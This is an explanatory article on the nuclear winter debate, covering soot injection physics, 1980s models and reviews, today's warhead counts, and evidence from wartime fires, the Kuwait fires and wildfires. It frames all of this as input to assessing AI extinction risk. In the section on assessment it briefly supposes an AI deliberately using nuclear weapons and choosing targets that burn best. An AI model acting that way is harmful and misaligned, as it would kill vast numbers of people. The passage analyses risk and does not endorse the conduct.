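# The nuclear winter dispute and its bearing on AI extinction assessments

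## What nuclear winter is and why AI risk assessments depend on it

Nuclear winter is the years of global cooling, darkness and drought that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. The fires, rather than the explosions themselves, would cool the planet. They send up soot, the dark, light-absorbing part of smoke, and soot that rises above the weather can circle the Earth for years and block sunlight. Harvests could then fail even in countries that were not attacked. Scientists first described the effect in the early 1980s and still disagree about how much soot would rise, how far temperatures would fall and how many people would starve.

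The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who has worked on the problem since the first studies, is one of the more pessimistic researchers. In the summary of a lecture at Stanford University, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he writes that nuclear explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could together kill ten times as many. Other researchers expect too little soot to reach the upper air to have much effect on the climate.

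This disagreement affects assessments of AI risk because nuclear war is one of the more concrete ways AI could kill people on a global scale, whether through a false warning in a crisis or through deliberate use of the weapons. Nuclear explosions kill people near their targets, but most of humanity does not live near one. A nuclear war could threaten everyone only if the harm spread to the rest of the world, and the main candidate for how that would happen is cold followed by hunger.

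### From detonation to soot

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, describes the two ways a nuclear weapon starts fires. A flash of heat can ignite flammable material several kilometres away, unless a hill or wall blocks it. The blast wave that follows breaks buildings open and starts more fires in the wreckage, though it also blows out some of the flames lit by the flash. Fire scientists have a poor understanding of how rubble burns compared with a standing building.

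The fires matter more to nuclear winter than the mushroom cloud does, because they can release many times more material. The cloud holds dust and weapon debris, most of which comes down as radioactive fallout, a separate harm that is not part of nuclear winter.

How the fires develop depends largely on the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area. With plenty of fuel, many ignitions and favourable weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a strong rising column of hot air. The inward wind holds the fire in place, so it generally burns nearly all the fuel inside its perimeter and then dies. With less fuel, the fire tends to form a front that moves with the wind. The difference matters because a firestorm can lift smoke much higher than a moving front can.

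To estimate how much soot comes out, researchers can borrow a formula that Wolfgang Seiler and Paul Crutzen published in 1980 for burning vegetation:

$$\text{soot emitted} = A \times F \times C \times e$$

Here *A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel load, *C* the fraction of the fuel that burns, and *e* the emission factor, the mass of soot per mass of fuel burned. For example, a fire might cover 10 square kilometres, with 20 kilograms of fuel on each square metre. If half of the fuel burns and 1% of what burns turns into soot, the fire emits a million kilograms of soot, or 1,000 tonnes. The usual unit in this field is the teragram (Tg), which is one million tonnes, so it would take a thousand such fires to emit one.

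The 50% and the 1% are just round numbers. The 20 kilograms is realistic for an American city, since a 1991 inventory cited by the National Academies put US urban fuel loads at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre. Toon and colleagues instead estimated fuel from population, at about 11 tonnes per inhabitant. In a district with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, that gives 110 kilograms per square metre, and the same fire would emit more than five times as much soot. A later study of Washington, D.C., found 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on land use. Because the four factors are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion.

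Only part of smoke is black carbon, which absorbs light strongly. Much of the rest is organic material, which absorbs less light. From here on, "soot" and "black carbon" mean the same thing.

### Why the height of the soot matters

Weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which ends about 7 kilometres up at the poles and close to 20 at the Equator. The stratosphere lies above it and extends to about 50 kilometres. Air in the troposphere generally gets colder with height, so warm air from below can keep rising and mix the layer. In the stratosphere, ozone absorbs sunlight and makes the air warmer with height, which strongly inhibits vertical mixing.

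Soot in the lower atmosphere lasts for days or weeks. Rain washes it out, or droplets form around it and carry it down; the National Academies give a lifetime of roughly one week for particles that take up water. The stratosphere has no rain, and gravity removes soot slowly. A particle a tenth of a micrometre across sinks about 8 centimetres a day in still air at ground-level pressure. It falls faster in the thinner air of the stratosphere, but still slowly enough to move mostly with the air, which takes about three years to circulate through the stratosphere. Particles there typically last from one to several years, so a tonne of soot in the stratosphere can block sunlight for at least fifty times as long as a tonne in the lower atmosphere.

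This is why researchers distinguish the soot that fires emit from the soot injection, the smaller mass that reaches the upper troposphere or the stratosphere. For example, the National Academies estimate that the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 released about 7.5 ± 5.0 Tg of smoke particles, of which about 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg reached the stratosphere. These figures count all smoke, of which soot was a small part, but they illustrate the gap. Figures in teragrams in this literature may refer to either emissions or injection, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

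Soot that reaches the upper troposphere counts towards the injection because it can rise into the stratosphere without further help from the fire. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which heat the air around them. The warm air expands, becomes lighter than its surroundings and rises, carrying the soot with it. This self-lofting can continue for weeks as long as the sun shines on the plume. It also counteracts the slow sinking of the particles, so they stay in the atmosphere longer.

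Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian fires as it rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. The modelling in *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* reproduced a climb to about 35 kilometres, helped by a rotating mass of air that the sun-warmed smoke created and sustained. Black carbon makes up only about 2% of the particle mass in smoke from the thunderclouds that large wildfires create, according to *Light absorption enhancement of black carbon in a pyrocumulonimbus cloud*, yet in 2017 it warmed the air around one Canadian plume by up to 7 °C. Smoke with a higher proportion of black carbon would rise faster and higher. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed that the smoke in the stratosphere is pure black carbon, but the National Academies caution that the true proportion is not well established.

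### From dimmer sunlight to famine

Smoke near the ground can warm the surface, whereas smoke high up cools it, as *Observing the climate impact of large wildfires on stratospheric temperature* notes for wildfires. Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, which heats the stratosphere and leaves less light to reach the ground. Land cools quickly, but oceans respond more slowly and, according to the National Academies, could stay disturbed for decades after the smoke has gone. Rainfall changes within about two weeks because less water evaporates from a cooler surface. The hot stratosphere also speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light can reach the ground.

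Once smoke is thick enough to block most sunlight, adding more blocks little extra. Doubling a large injection of soot therefore less than doubles the loss of sunlight, and scaling up from a small war in proportion to the soot can greatly overstate the dimming from a large one.

Cold, drought and darkness together damage crops. A single freezing night at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, and so can a season a few weeks too short for the grain to ripen. Whether a failed harvest leads to famine depends on how much food is stored, whether governments still function, and how people respond, for example by slaughtering livestock instead of feeding them, trading, banning exports or hoarding. The National Academies judge that the uncertainty in this chain is relatively greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the human response.

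### The weapons that exist today

How much could burn depends first on how many weapons exist. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard yearly count. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The breakdown by country comes from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

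| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is far below the Cold War peak of about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

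No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*, observed that the two countries' strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

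The size of a country's arsenal is only a loose upper bound on how many weapons it would use in a war. The National Academies think a country is more likely to fire around half of its weapons than all of them, and the largest war they propose for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads. Targets matter too, because there is much less to burn around a missile silo in open grassland than in a city centre.

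### What an assessment of AI has to settle

Discussions of AI risk often conflate extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human being. Collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and industry over most of the world, with some people surviving. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a collapse counts as one only if the survivors never recover.

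A war that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. It would be by far the worst event in history, but it would be far from extinction. Michael Vermeer, whose team at the research institute RAND studied in 2025 whether AI could end humanity, makes the same point about disease in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He writes that a germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8 billion people to 8,000, a catastrophe would have to kill 99.9999% of them. The last people alive would be mostly those living where the cold was mildest or the food most plentiful.

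Anyone who wants to say how likely AI is to end humanity by way of a nuclear war therefore has to answer three questions. How probable is the war? How severe are its effects? Does anyone survive, and do the survivors recover? In symbols, with *s* standing for each possible level of severity:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{war}) \times \sum_s P(s \mid \text{war}) \times P(\text{no survivors or no recovery} \mid s)$$

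An estimate for extinction alone omits "or no recovery" from the last term. Because the terms are multiplied, a high chance of war does not by itself imply a high overall risk. The terms also depend on one another, because the cause of a war affects its severity. A war that starts from a false alarm would presumably follow existing military plans, while an AI trying to kill as many people as possible might target whatever burns best.

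The soot dispute is about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon at the University of Colorado and their colleagues (the Rutgers-Colorado group) have models that show severe cooling. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, have run fire simulations that put little soot in the stratosphere. The two groups can start from the same war with the same number of warheads and still reach different results, and the National Academies name the mass of particles that reaches the stratosphere as one of the main reasons. For an AI extinction assessment, a finding that little soot rises would settle more than a finding that a great deal does. If little rises, a nuclear winter that kills everyone is close to ruled out, although the war still kills on a vast scale through blast, fire, fallout and the collapse of services. If a great deal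 rises, extinction remains an open question, because even if famine kills most of humanity, the assessor still has to work out what happens to everybody else.

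## The first calculations, 1982 to 1990

Before 1982, scientists who studied the long-term effects of nuclear war worried about fallout, ozone loss and dust. They came to consider smoke almost by accident. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had recently collected smoke samples in Brazil to check how much carbon dioxide came from forest clearing. According to the history *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he then read a 1975 National Academy report on nuclear war and worried that the report focused on dust and took too little account of smoke from burning cities and forests.

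Crutzen and the chemist John Birks published the first calculations in 1982, in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They considered wars of 5,750 and 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) and assumed that wildfires would burn for two months. According to the National Academies' summary, they expected 200 to 400 Tg of particles to spread across half of the Northern Hemisphere. They estimated that this would cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of between 2, which would still leave a bright day, and 150, which would make noon almost as dim as sunset.

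They did not estimate temperatures but concluded that famine and disease would afflict all but a few survivors (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*). Two years later, *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires* (Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl, 1984) added cities and industry to the calculation and found that the fires could produce more than 100 Tg of black smoke.

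### The TTAPS study

The first temperature estimates came from *Nuclear Winter* (1983), a paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, usually called TTAPS after their initials. Several of them came to the problem from planetary science. Sagan explains in a *Parade* magazine article, also titled *Nuclear Winter* (1983), that they first calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth. The answer, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then began working with Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years and who, according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, coined the term "nuclear winter".

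TTAPS covered wars from 100 to 25,000 megatons. In the baseline case of 5,000 megatons, fires emitted about 225 Tg of smoke. Ordinary urban and suburban fires supplied about 52% of it and wildfires 34%. Firestorms in city centres and long-burning fires at fossil fuel sites added 6% each. About 30% of the smoke, or some 68 Tg, was black carbon. Only about 5% of the smoke went straight into the stratosphere, so most of it started out where rain could reach it.

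The study measured the thickness of the smoke by its optical depth, τ. The fraction of direct sunlight that gets through a layer is

$$\frac{I}{I_0} = e^{-\tau}$$

for a sun directly overhead. An optical depth of 0.5 lets through 61% of the direct beam, a depth of 5 lets through 0.7%, and a depth of 20 about two billionths. (Scattered light also reaches the ground, so the total dimming is weaker than that.) Across its scenarios, TTAPS found optical depths of roughly 0.5 to 20, lasting three or four weeks. For many wars of several thousand megatons, *Nuclear Winter* gave average light levels of a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C. The baseline minimum was about −23 °C, a drop of some 35 °C in the middle of a continent.

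Soot caused most of this cooling. According to Physics Today, dust alone might lower the Northern Hemisphere's average yearly temperature by about 1 °C. The importance of soot is why the 100-megaton case attracted so much attention. It was an attack on cities alone, using about 0.8% of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, but the calculated effect on the climate was still severe because cities hold so much flammable material.

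### What a single column of air leaves out

TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which calculated temperature only as a function of height. A single column of air represented a hemisphere. The model calculated how much sunlight the smoke absorbed at each level, how much reached the ground, and how much heat the ground and air radiated away, and used these amounts to find the temperature at each height.

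The largest omission was the ocean. Ossoff (2016) describes the model as a planet covered entirely in land. Water holds far more heat than air. By a rough calculation, if the surface loses 100 watts per square metre more than it receives for 30 days, and all of that heat comes from the air above, the air cools by about 26 °C. If the heat comes from the top 50 metres of the sea instead, the water cools by little more than 1 °C.

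A single-column model also has no winds to carry ocean warmth inland, so every place cools like the interior of a continent. It has no seasons and uses the year's average sunlight, whereas in January the northern continents are already cold and have little sunlight to lose. Finally, the model spreads smoke evenly, while real smoke would be patchy for weeks and let sunlight through the gaps.

These simplifications exaggerate the cooling if one reads the result as a forecast for the whole world. TTAPS assumed that the oceans would reduce the temperature drop in continental interiors by about 30%. The single-column model could also understate the cold, because it cannot show smoke warming in the sun, rising and spreading towards the equator, which would make the cold last longer and reach further.

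### The biologists' extinction claim

The same volume of *Science* carried *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues, including Sagan. The claim that nuclear winter might kill everyone originated in this paper.

*Message of the Late President Andropov to IPPNW* reproduces a longer version of the conclusion, which assumes that the war would directly cause perhaps 2 billion casualties. Cold and darkness would then severely restrict the growth of crops and wild plants for a year or more. The remaining people would face starvation in freezing darkness and near-lethal doses of radiation, and eventually there might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. If the cold and darkness spread to the Southern Hemisphere, ecosystems could fail worldwide. Even if the cold and darkness did not spread that far, the collapse of trade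 would have severe consequences there. The population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and extinction "cannot be excluded".

Most of this argument concerns the Northern Hemisphere. Extinction would require conditions to become about as bad in places such as New Zealand and Argentina, and the physics behind the paper was weakest on the Southern Hemisphere. The biologists took their temperatures from TTAPS, which used a single-column model that did not represent the two hemispheres separately. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, cited evidence that sun-warmed smoke would cross the equator within weeks, but he also expected the south to be less cold and less dark than the north.

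"Cannot be excluded" is also a very weak statement, compatible with a probability of one in three or one in a million. *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* presented its conclusions as the consensus of a scientific meeting, but the participants had agreed only that nobody could rule extinction out.

### Three-dimensional models

Within three years several groups had replaced the column model with three-dimensional models. These divide the atmosphere into boxes over a map of real continents and oceans, and calculate the winds that carry heat and smoke between the boxes. The best-known result came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986). They included the moderating effect of the oceans and found something closer to a "nuclear fall", meaning autumn. According to Ossoff, they considered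 the outcome apocalyptic only in the worst case.

Scouras and colleagues list three other studies from the Cold War years that found less severe cooling than TTAPS and four that found broadly similar results. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, replied that the new models still showed land temperatures falling by up to 35 °C within a week in the summer half of the year. He argued that, when compared properly, the models' results were very similar to those of TTAPS.

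His criticism was valid but narrow. The 35 °C figure in the newer models describes the worst places under dense smoke, and averages over whole regions were lower. The TTAPS figure of −23 °C similarly describes a continental interior. It was misleading as a global temperature, but not far off for Kansas or Kazakhstan during an especially cold week.

The change from nuclear winter to nuclear autumn matters less for food than it seems to. Wheat does not ripen if July temperatures fall to October levels. Michael MacCracken, who worked on the problem at the Livermore weapons laboratory, said in a 2012 email discussion, *nuclear winter, from the archives*, that the crop is lost whether the cooling is a few degrees or a few tens of degrees. The milder models therefore no longer predicted a frozen planet, but the danger of famine largely remained.

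### The official reviews

Two large reviews assessed the evidence. The first was the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), which the US Department of Defense had requested in early 1983, before TTAPS appeared. Its committee included Birks, Toon and Turco, but also a physicist from Los Alamos and two retired admirals.

The committee imagined a war that used about half of the world's arsenal. Some 25,000 warheads, half of them small tactical weapons, exploded with a total yield of 6,500 megatons, of which 1,500 fell on targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. The committee assumed that three-quarters of the burnable material in the affected parts of those cities would burn, and that moisture in the rising plumes would remove half of the urban smoke. It also assumed that half of the remaining particles would leave the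 lower atmosphere within 3 days. In the upper troposphere, where it expected removal to be slower than normal, this would take 30 days.

In the simulations cited in the committee's summary, a summer war lowered average temperatures on the northern mid-latitude continents by 10 to 25 °C, and by much less along the coasts. The same war in winter might change temperatures there very little. The committee would not endorse any specific number with confidence. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over large parts of the northern temperate zone, and warned that the true effects could be milder or worse than its baseline.

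The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published the second review in two volumes in 1985 and 1986, after three years of work by some 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* avoided both minimum and worst-case assumptions. It estimated that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first day's rain, including about 30 Tg of black carbon. Spread over the northern mid-latitudes, that much black carbon would block at least 90% of sunlight.

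| Study | War (megatons) | Smoke (Tg) | Cooling of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | 5,750 and 10,000 | 200–400 | not estimated |
| TTAPS, 1983, baseline | 5,000 | 225 | up to about 35 °C in continental interiors |
| National Research Council, 1985, baseline | 6,500 | 180 | 10–25 °C on average in summer, little in winter |
| SCOPE, 1985–86 | about 6,000 | 50–150 after early rain | 20–40 °C under dense smoke, spring to early autumn |

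The last column mixes averages with local extremes, so SCOPE's higher numbers do not mean it projected a colder world than the National Research Council did. SCOPE projected that, on average, the northern summer would turn into autumn or early winter for weeks or more, and most of the rain would stop. The monsoon that subtropical farming depends on could almost disappear.

SCOPE also estimated how long the effects would last and how they would reach the Southern Hemisphere, which a single-column model could not do. It found that smoke from a spring or summer war could warm, rise and then stay up for a year or more, cooling the globe by several degrees for months to years. It expected a thin veil of smoke over the Southern Hemisphere within a week or two, but a temperature drop of no more than several degrees in the mid-latitudes, where it would already be winter. Larger effects were possible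 in the following southern spring and summer, in scenarios that SCOPE considered more severe but less probable. Cooling of several degrees can ruin harvests, but it is much milder than the conditions that the biologists' extinction argument needed.

Both reviews agreed that the number of explosions over cities mattered more than total megatonnage. This weakened one early criticism of TTAPS. In *Smoke Production from Multiple Nuclear Explosions in Nonurban Areas* (1985), Small and Bush found 10 to 100 times less fuel around rural targets than earlier studies had assumed. SCOPE then raised their estimate about tenfold, but as Turco pointed out, wildland smoke was secondary either way. Removing all of it from the TTAPS baseline would still leave about 150 Tg of smoke, and the remaining smoke would be sootier than what was removed.

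*Climate and Smoke*, the TTAPS team's 1990 update, put the emissions from a major war at 20 to 290 Tg, a more than fourteenfold range. Models of the atmosphere had improved faster than knowledge of the fires. Other work from the early 1990s, which Scouras and colleagues review, simulated the atmosphere and ocean together over longer periods. It still predicted average land cooling of 10 to 20 °C and the collapse of monsoons, with parts of the ocean up to 5 °C colder 20 months after the war.

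### Sagan, Teller and Seitz

The science was political from the start. The authors announced their findings at a Washington conference on 31 October and 1 November 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared on 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, relays one participant's guess that the story got so much coverage because reporters returning from the US invasion of Grenada had run out of news. Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that arsenals had to shrink to a small percentage of their size at the time. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at 500 to 2,000 warheads, far below the 9,745 in military stockpiles today.

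Sagan's best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a Livermore physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes their dispute. Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could be suicidal, because smoke from the enemy's cities would also ruin the attacker's climate. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know by how much.

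Teller was right about the uncertainties, and the National Research Council said much the same. But such uncertainty is no reason to expect a mild outcome, because the calculations could overstate or understate the effects. The American and Soviet governments both used the theory to support policies they already had. Ronald Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of missile defence, and Soviet officials cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war.

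Ross's account of the scientific split oversimplifies the 1980s. It attributes the split to institutional interest, with university and civilian scientists finding severe effects and weapons laboratories playing them down. But MacCracken of Livermore was an author of the SCOPE volume, and Robert Malone of Los Alamos published simulations with Toon that supported the theory. A study's funding is a reason to check its assumptions, but it is not evidence of how much soot rises.

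The physicist Russell Seitz attacked both the science and the publicity, and was still doing so decades later. In *Nuclear winter was and is debatable*, Seitz (2011) argues that TTAPS overestimated the smoke and that better models had "dramatically reduced" the predicted cooling. He quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Seitz also compares TTAPS with a 2007 study by Alan Robock and colleagues, and finds that the projection had shrunk from Siberian cold to a drop of a few degrees.

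In the 2012 email discussion, Robock answered that Seitz was comparing different wars. The 2007 study assumed 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs totaling 1.5 megatons, and it reported an average for the whole globe, 70% of which is ocean. TTAPS described a continental interior after a war thousands of times larger. Robock estimated that the larger war produced about 100 times as much smoke, which seems too high. The baseline figures are 225 Tg for TTAPS and 5 Tg for the 2007 study, a factor of 45, or about 14 if only black carbon is counted. His objection still stands, because a fair test of TTAPS has to use a large war, as some modern climate models do.

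Seitz had a stronger case about the early publicity. MacCracken, who defended the broader theory in the same discussion, agreed that TTAPS had projected freezing for the whole world and that SCOPE had to modify that projection. He thought "nuclear winter" survived mainly as a metaphor for the combined damage from cold, drought and the breakdown of trade.

### Settled and unsettled by 1990

Thomas Malone wrote in a letter to *The Scientist*, *Nuclear Winter*, that SCOPE had resolved the scientific issue in 1985. He was close to right about how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of smoke. By 1990 few specialists denied that a hundred teragrams of sooty smoke high over the northern continents in summer would cause severe cooling, though the idea of a uniform deep freeze had little support. They also broadly agreed that the season mattered, that coasts would suffer less than interiors,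 and that sunlight could lift the smoke.

SCOPE assumed that early rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke, and called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment of the time. The choice within that range makes little difference, since 50 to 70% of the smoke survives. But if rain removed 95%, the injection would be at least ten times smaller. Nobody had measured a comparable fire. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 would soon give both sides a real case to argue over, though they were not city fires.

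In December 1984 Knox, a Livermore scientist, sent colleagues the National Research Council's summary (Knox 1984, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*). He complained that it had played down the uncertainty about emissions from urban and forest fires, which might be larger than the uncertainty about early rain.

The Southern Hemisphere remained the least studied part of the problem, although it matters most for extinction. SCOPE asked for closer study of it and of the low latitudes, where few bombs would fall and the change in climate would be the main physical threat.

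## What real fires, eruptions and impacts show

No nuclear war has burned dozens of modern cities, but most steps in the proposed sequence from city fires to global cooling have happened separately. Bombers have burned cities, wildfires have sent smoke into the stratosphere, volcanoes have cooled the planet, and an asteroid impact once darkened it, though none of these events closely matches a nuclear war.

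### The city fires of the Second World War

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities that nuclear weapons have set on fire. The fire in Hiroshima burned about 13 square kilometres. Nagasaki's fire covered roughly a quarter of that area, and the National Academies list possible reasons: less fuel, firebreaks, and hills that shielded part of the city from the flash. The two bombs were similar in power, so it is risky to assume that every weapon would burn as large an area as the Hiroshima bomb did.

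Records of how high smoke rose from wartime city fires are poor. One estimate for the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943, which conventional bombs started, puts the top of the plume at 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the bottom of the stratosphere. Estimates for Hiroshima range from about 8 kilometres, well inside the troposphere, to about 16 kilometres, near or above the bottom of the stratosphere.

The two atomic bombs caused only a small part of the burning in Japan. Between 3 February and 9 August 1945, American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, about 35 times the burned area of Hiroshima. Robock and Zambri, in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018), looked for a trace of all this smoke in the climate record. They estimated the soot that reached the stratosphere as

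$$M = A \times F \times E \times R \times L$$

where *A* and *F* are again the burned area and the fuel load, *E* is the fraction of the fuel that becomes soot (1.6%), *R* the fraction that rain does not remove (80%), and *L* the fraction that gets from the upper troposphere into the stratosphere. They set *L* at about a half, because most of the cities burned at night, when there was no sunlight to lift the smoke. The result was about 0.5 Tg in the stratosphere, from an injection of 0.5 to 1 Tg into the upper troposphere. Scaled down from earlier simulations, that much soot should have cooled the globe by 0.1 to 0.2 °C.

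Temperature records show no clear signal of cooling from the smoke of Second World War fires. Average land temperatures fell by about 0.1 °C in 1945, but the cold came at the start of the year, before most of the fires. Climate models without war smoke show yearly variations of about the same size. Ocean records can't settle the question, because changes in how ships measured water temperature created a false drop of about 0.3 °C just after the war.

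A serious objection to this test is that the soot estimate has no error range, although Robock and Zambri call it "extremely uncertain". If 2 Tg of soot went up, the expected cooling would be about 0.4 °C, and its absence would count against the climate models. If only 0.05 Tg went up, the expected cooling would be about 0.01 °C, which is too small to detect.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a fuel load of 1.6 kilograms per square metre for Hiroshima, which would yield only 0.005 Tg. Producing 0.5 Tg would take about 170 kilograms per square metre, eight times the highest value in the 1991 inventory of American cities. The printed fuel load is probably a mistake, since a city of wooden houses must have held more. But even the American values of 14 to 21 kilograms would yield only 0.04 to 0.06 Tg.

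Measurements of sunlight also suggest less soot. Mountain observatories in Chile and California recorded slightly weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945, equivalent to about 0.5 watts per square metre less averaged over the globe. Half a teragram of soot should have blocked about twice as much. Robock and Zambri conclude that, if the observations were right, their soot estimate was probably too high.

This makes the 2 Tg case unlikely, so the lack of cooling is weak evidence against the climate models. But it raises a different problem for the theory, because fires that burned an area equal to 35 Hiroshimas may have sent up less soot than the Rutgers-Colorado group's method predicts. The Japanese fires are only loosely comparable to a nuclear war, since they were spread over six months and the soot had time to thin out between raids.

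### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as Iraqi forces began to burn Kuwait's oil installations, several of the scientists behind the nuclear winter theory publicly forecast how the fires would affect the climate. Sagan said on American television that the effects would be very similar to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused crop failures on two continents, according to Discover (1992). Turco calculated that the Middle East could cool by up to about 3 °C. The main fear was that a cooler Tibetan plateau would stop the Asian monsoon.

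Birks was more cautious and thought that significant climate effects would require 300 to 500 burning wells, which would consume 2 million barrels of oil a day and emit a million tonnes of soot in a month (Roylance 1991, *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*). The atmospheric scientist Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the consensus among scientists was against worldwide effects (*Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*).

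The fires easily passed Birks's threshold. The retreating Iraqi army set fire to 610 wells and other installations, and in late spring they were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992), used two research aircraft to measure the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. They found that the fires emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or 0.1 Tg a month. Per barrel, that is less than a twentieth of what Birks had assumed.

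The aircraft never found smoke above 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which begins there at about 13 kilometres. The smoke had severe local effects. Discover reports temperatures in Kuwait as much as 11 °C below normal and the coldest May on record in Bahrain. But the monsoon did not disappear, and Hobbs and Radke judged the global effects insignificant.

Several things kept the smoke low. The wells burned as hundreds of fires with separate plumes, and none was intense enough to break through the layers of stable air common over the Gulf. Sunlight heated the smoke by about 25 °C per day around noon and caused some self-lofting, but this did not carry the smoke very high. The smoke was also paler than expected. Only 15 to 20% of its mass was soot, and about 30% was salt from brine that came up with the oil. Finally, the particles attracted water. According to Discover, the forecasters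 had assumed that oil and water would not mix, and had expected 75 to 90% of the smoke to escape the rain.

Sagan's forecast was therefore wrong about both the amount of soot and the ability of sunlight to lift it. The Kuwait result does not apply directly to cities, however. A firestorm concentrates its heat in a single column, and in moist air, water vapour condensing in that column releases more heat, which can add several kilometres to its height. This effect is much weaker in desert air. Kuwait shows that sunlight does not always lift dark smoke, but a burning city might send its smoke higher to begin with.

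The soot measurements are easier to apply to a nuclear war. Nuclear winter modelers of the time assumed that burning petroleum turns 3 to 10% of its mass into soot, with an average of 6%, and that petroleum would supply about 34% of all the soot in a war. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes. They thought that pools of burning oil were a better model for a war, and measured 1.6 and 2.8% for two of them. Replacing the 6% average with the pool-fire values would cut the total soot from a war by about 18 to 25%, which matters but is far too little to settle the dispute.

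### Wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere

On 12 August 2017, forest fires in western Canada created a thunderstorm that carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. Within two months, satellites had tracked the smoke up to 23 kilometres, in the stratosphere. Toon says in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that scientists had predicted such self-lofting in the 1980s but had never observed it before.

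Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), used the speed of the smoke's rise to estimate how much black carbon it contained. They ran a climate model with the same mass of smoke, 0.3 Tg, but different shares of black carbon. The simulated plume rose to 18 kilometres with 1% black carbon and to 25 kilometres with 5%. A share of 2% matched satellite observations best, which means that only about 0.006 Tg of soot lifted the whole plume. In a run where the soot did not heat the air, the smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere sooner.

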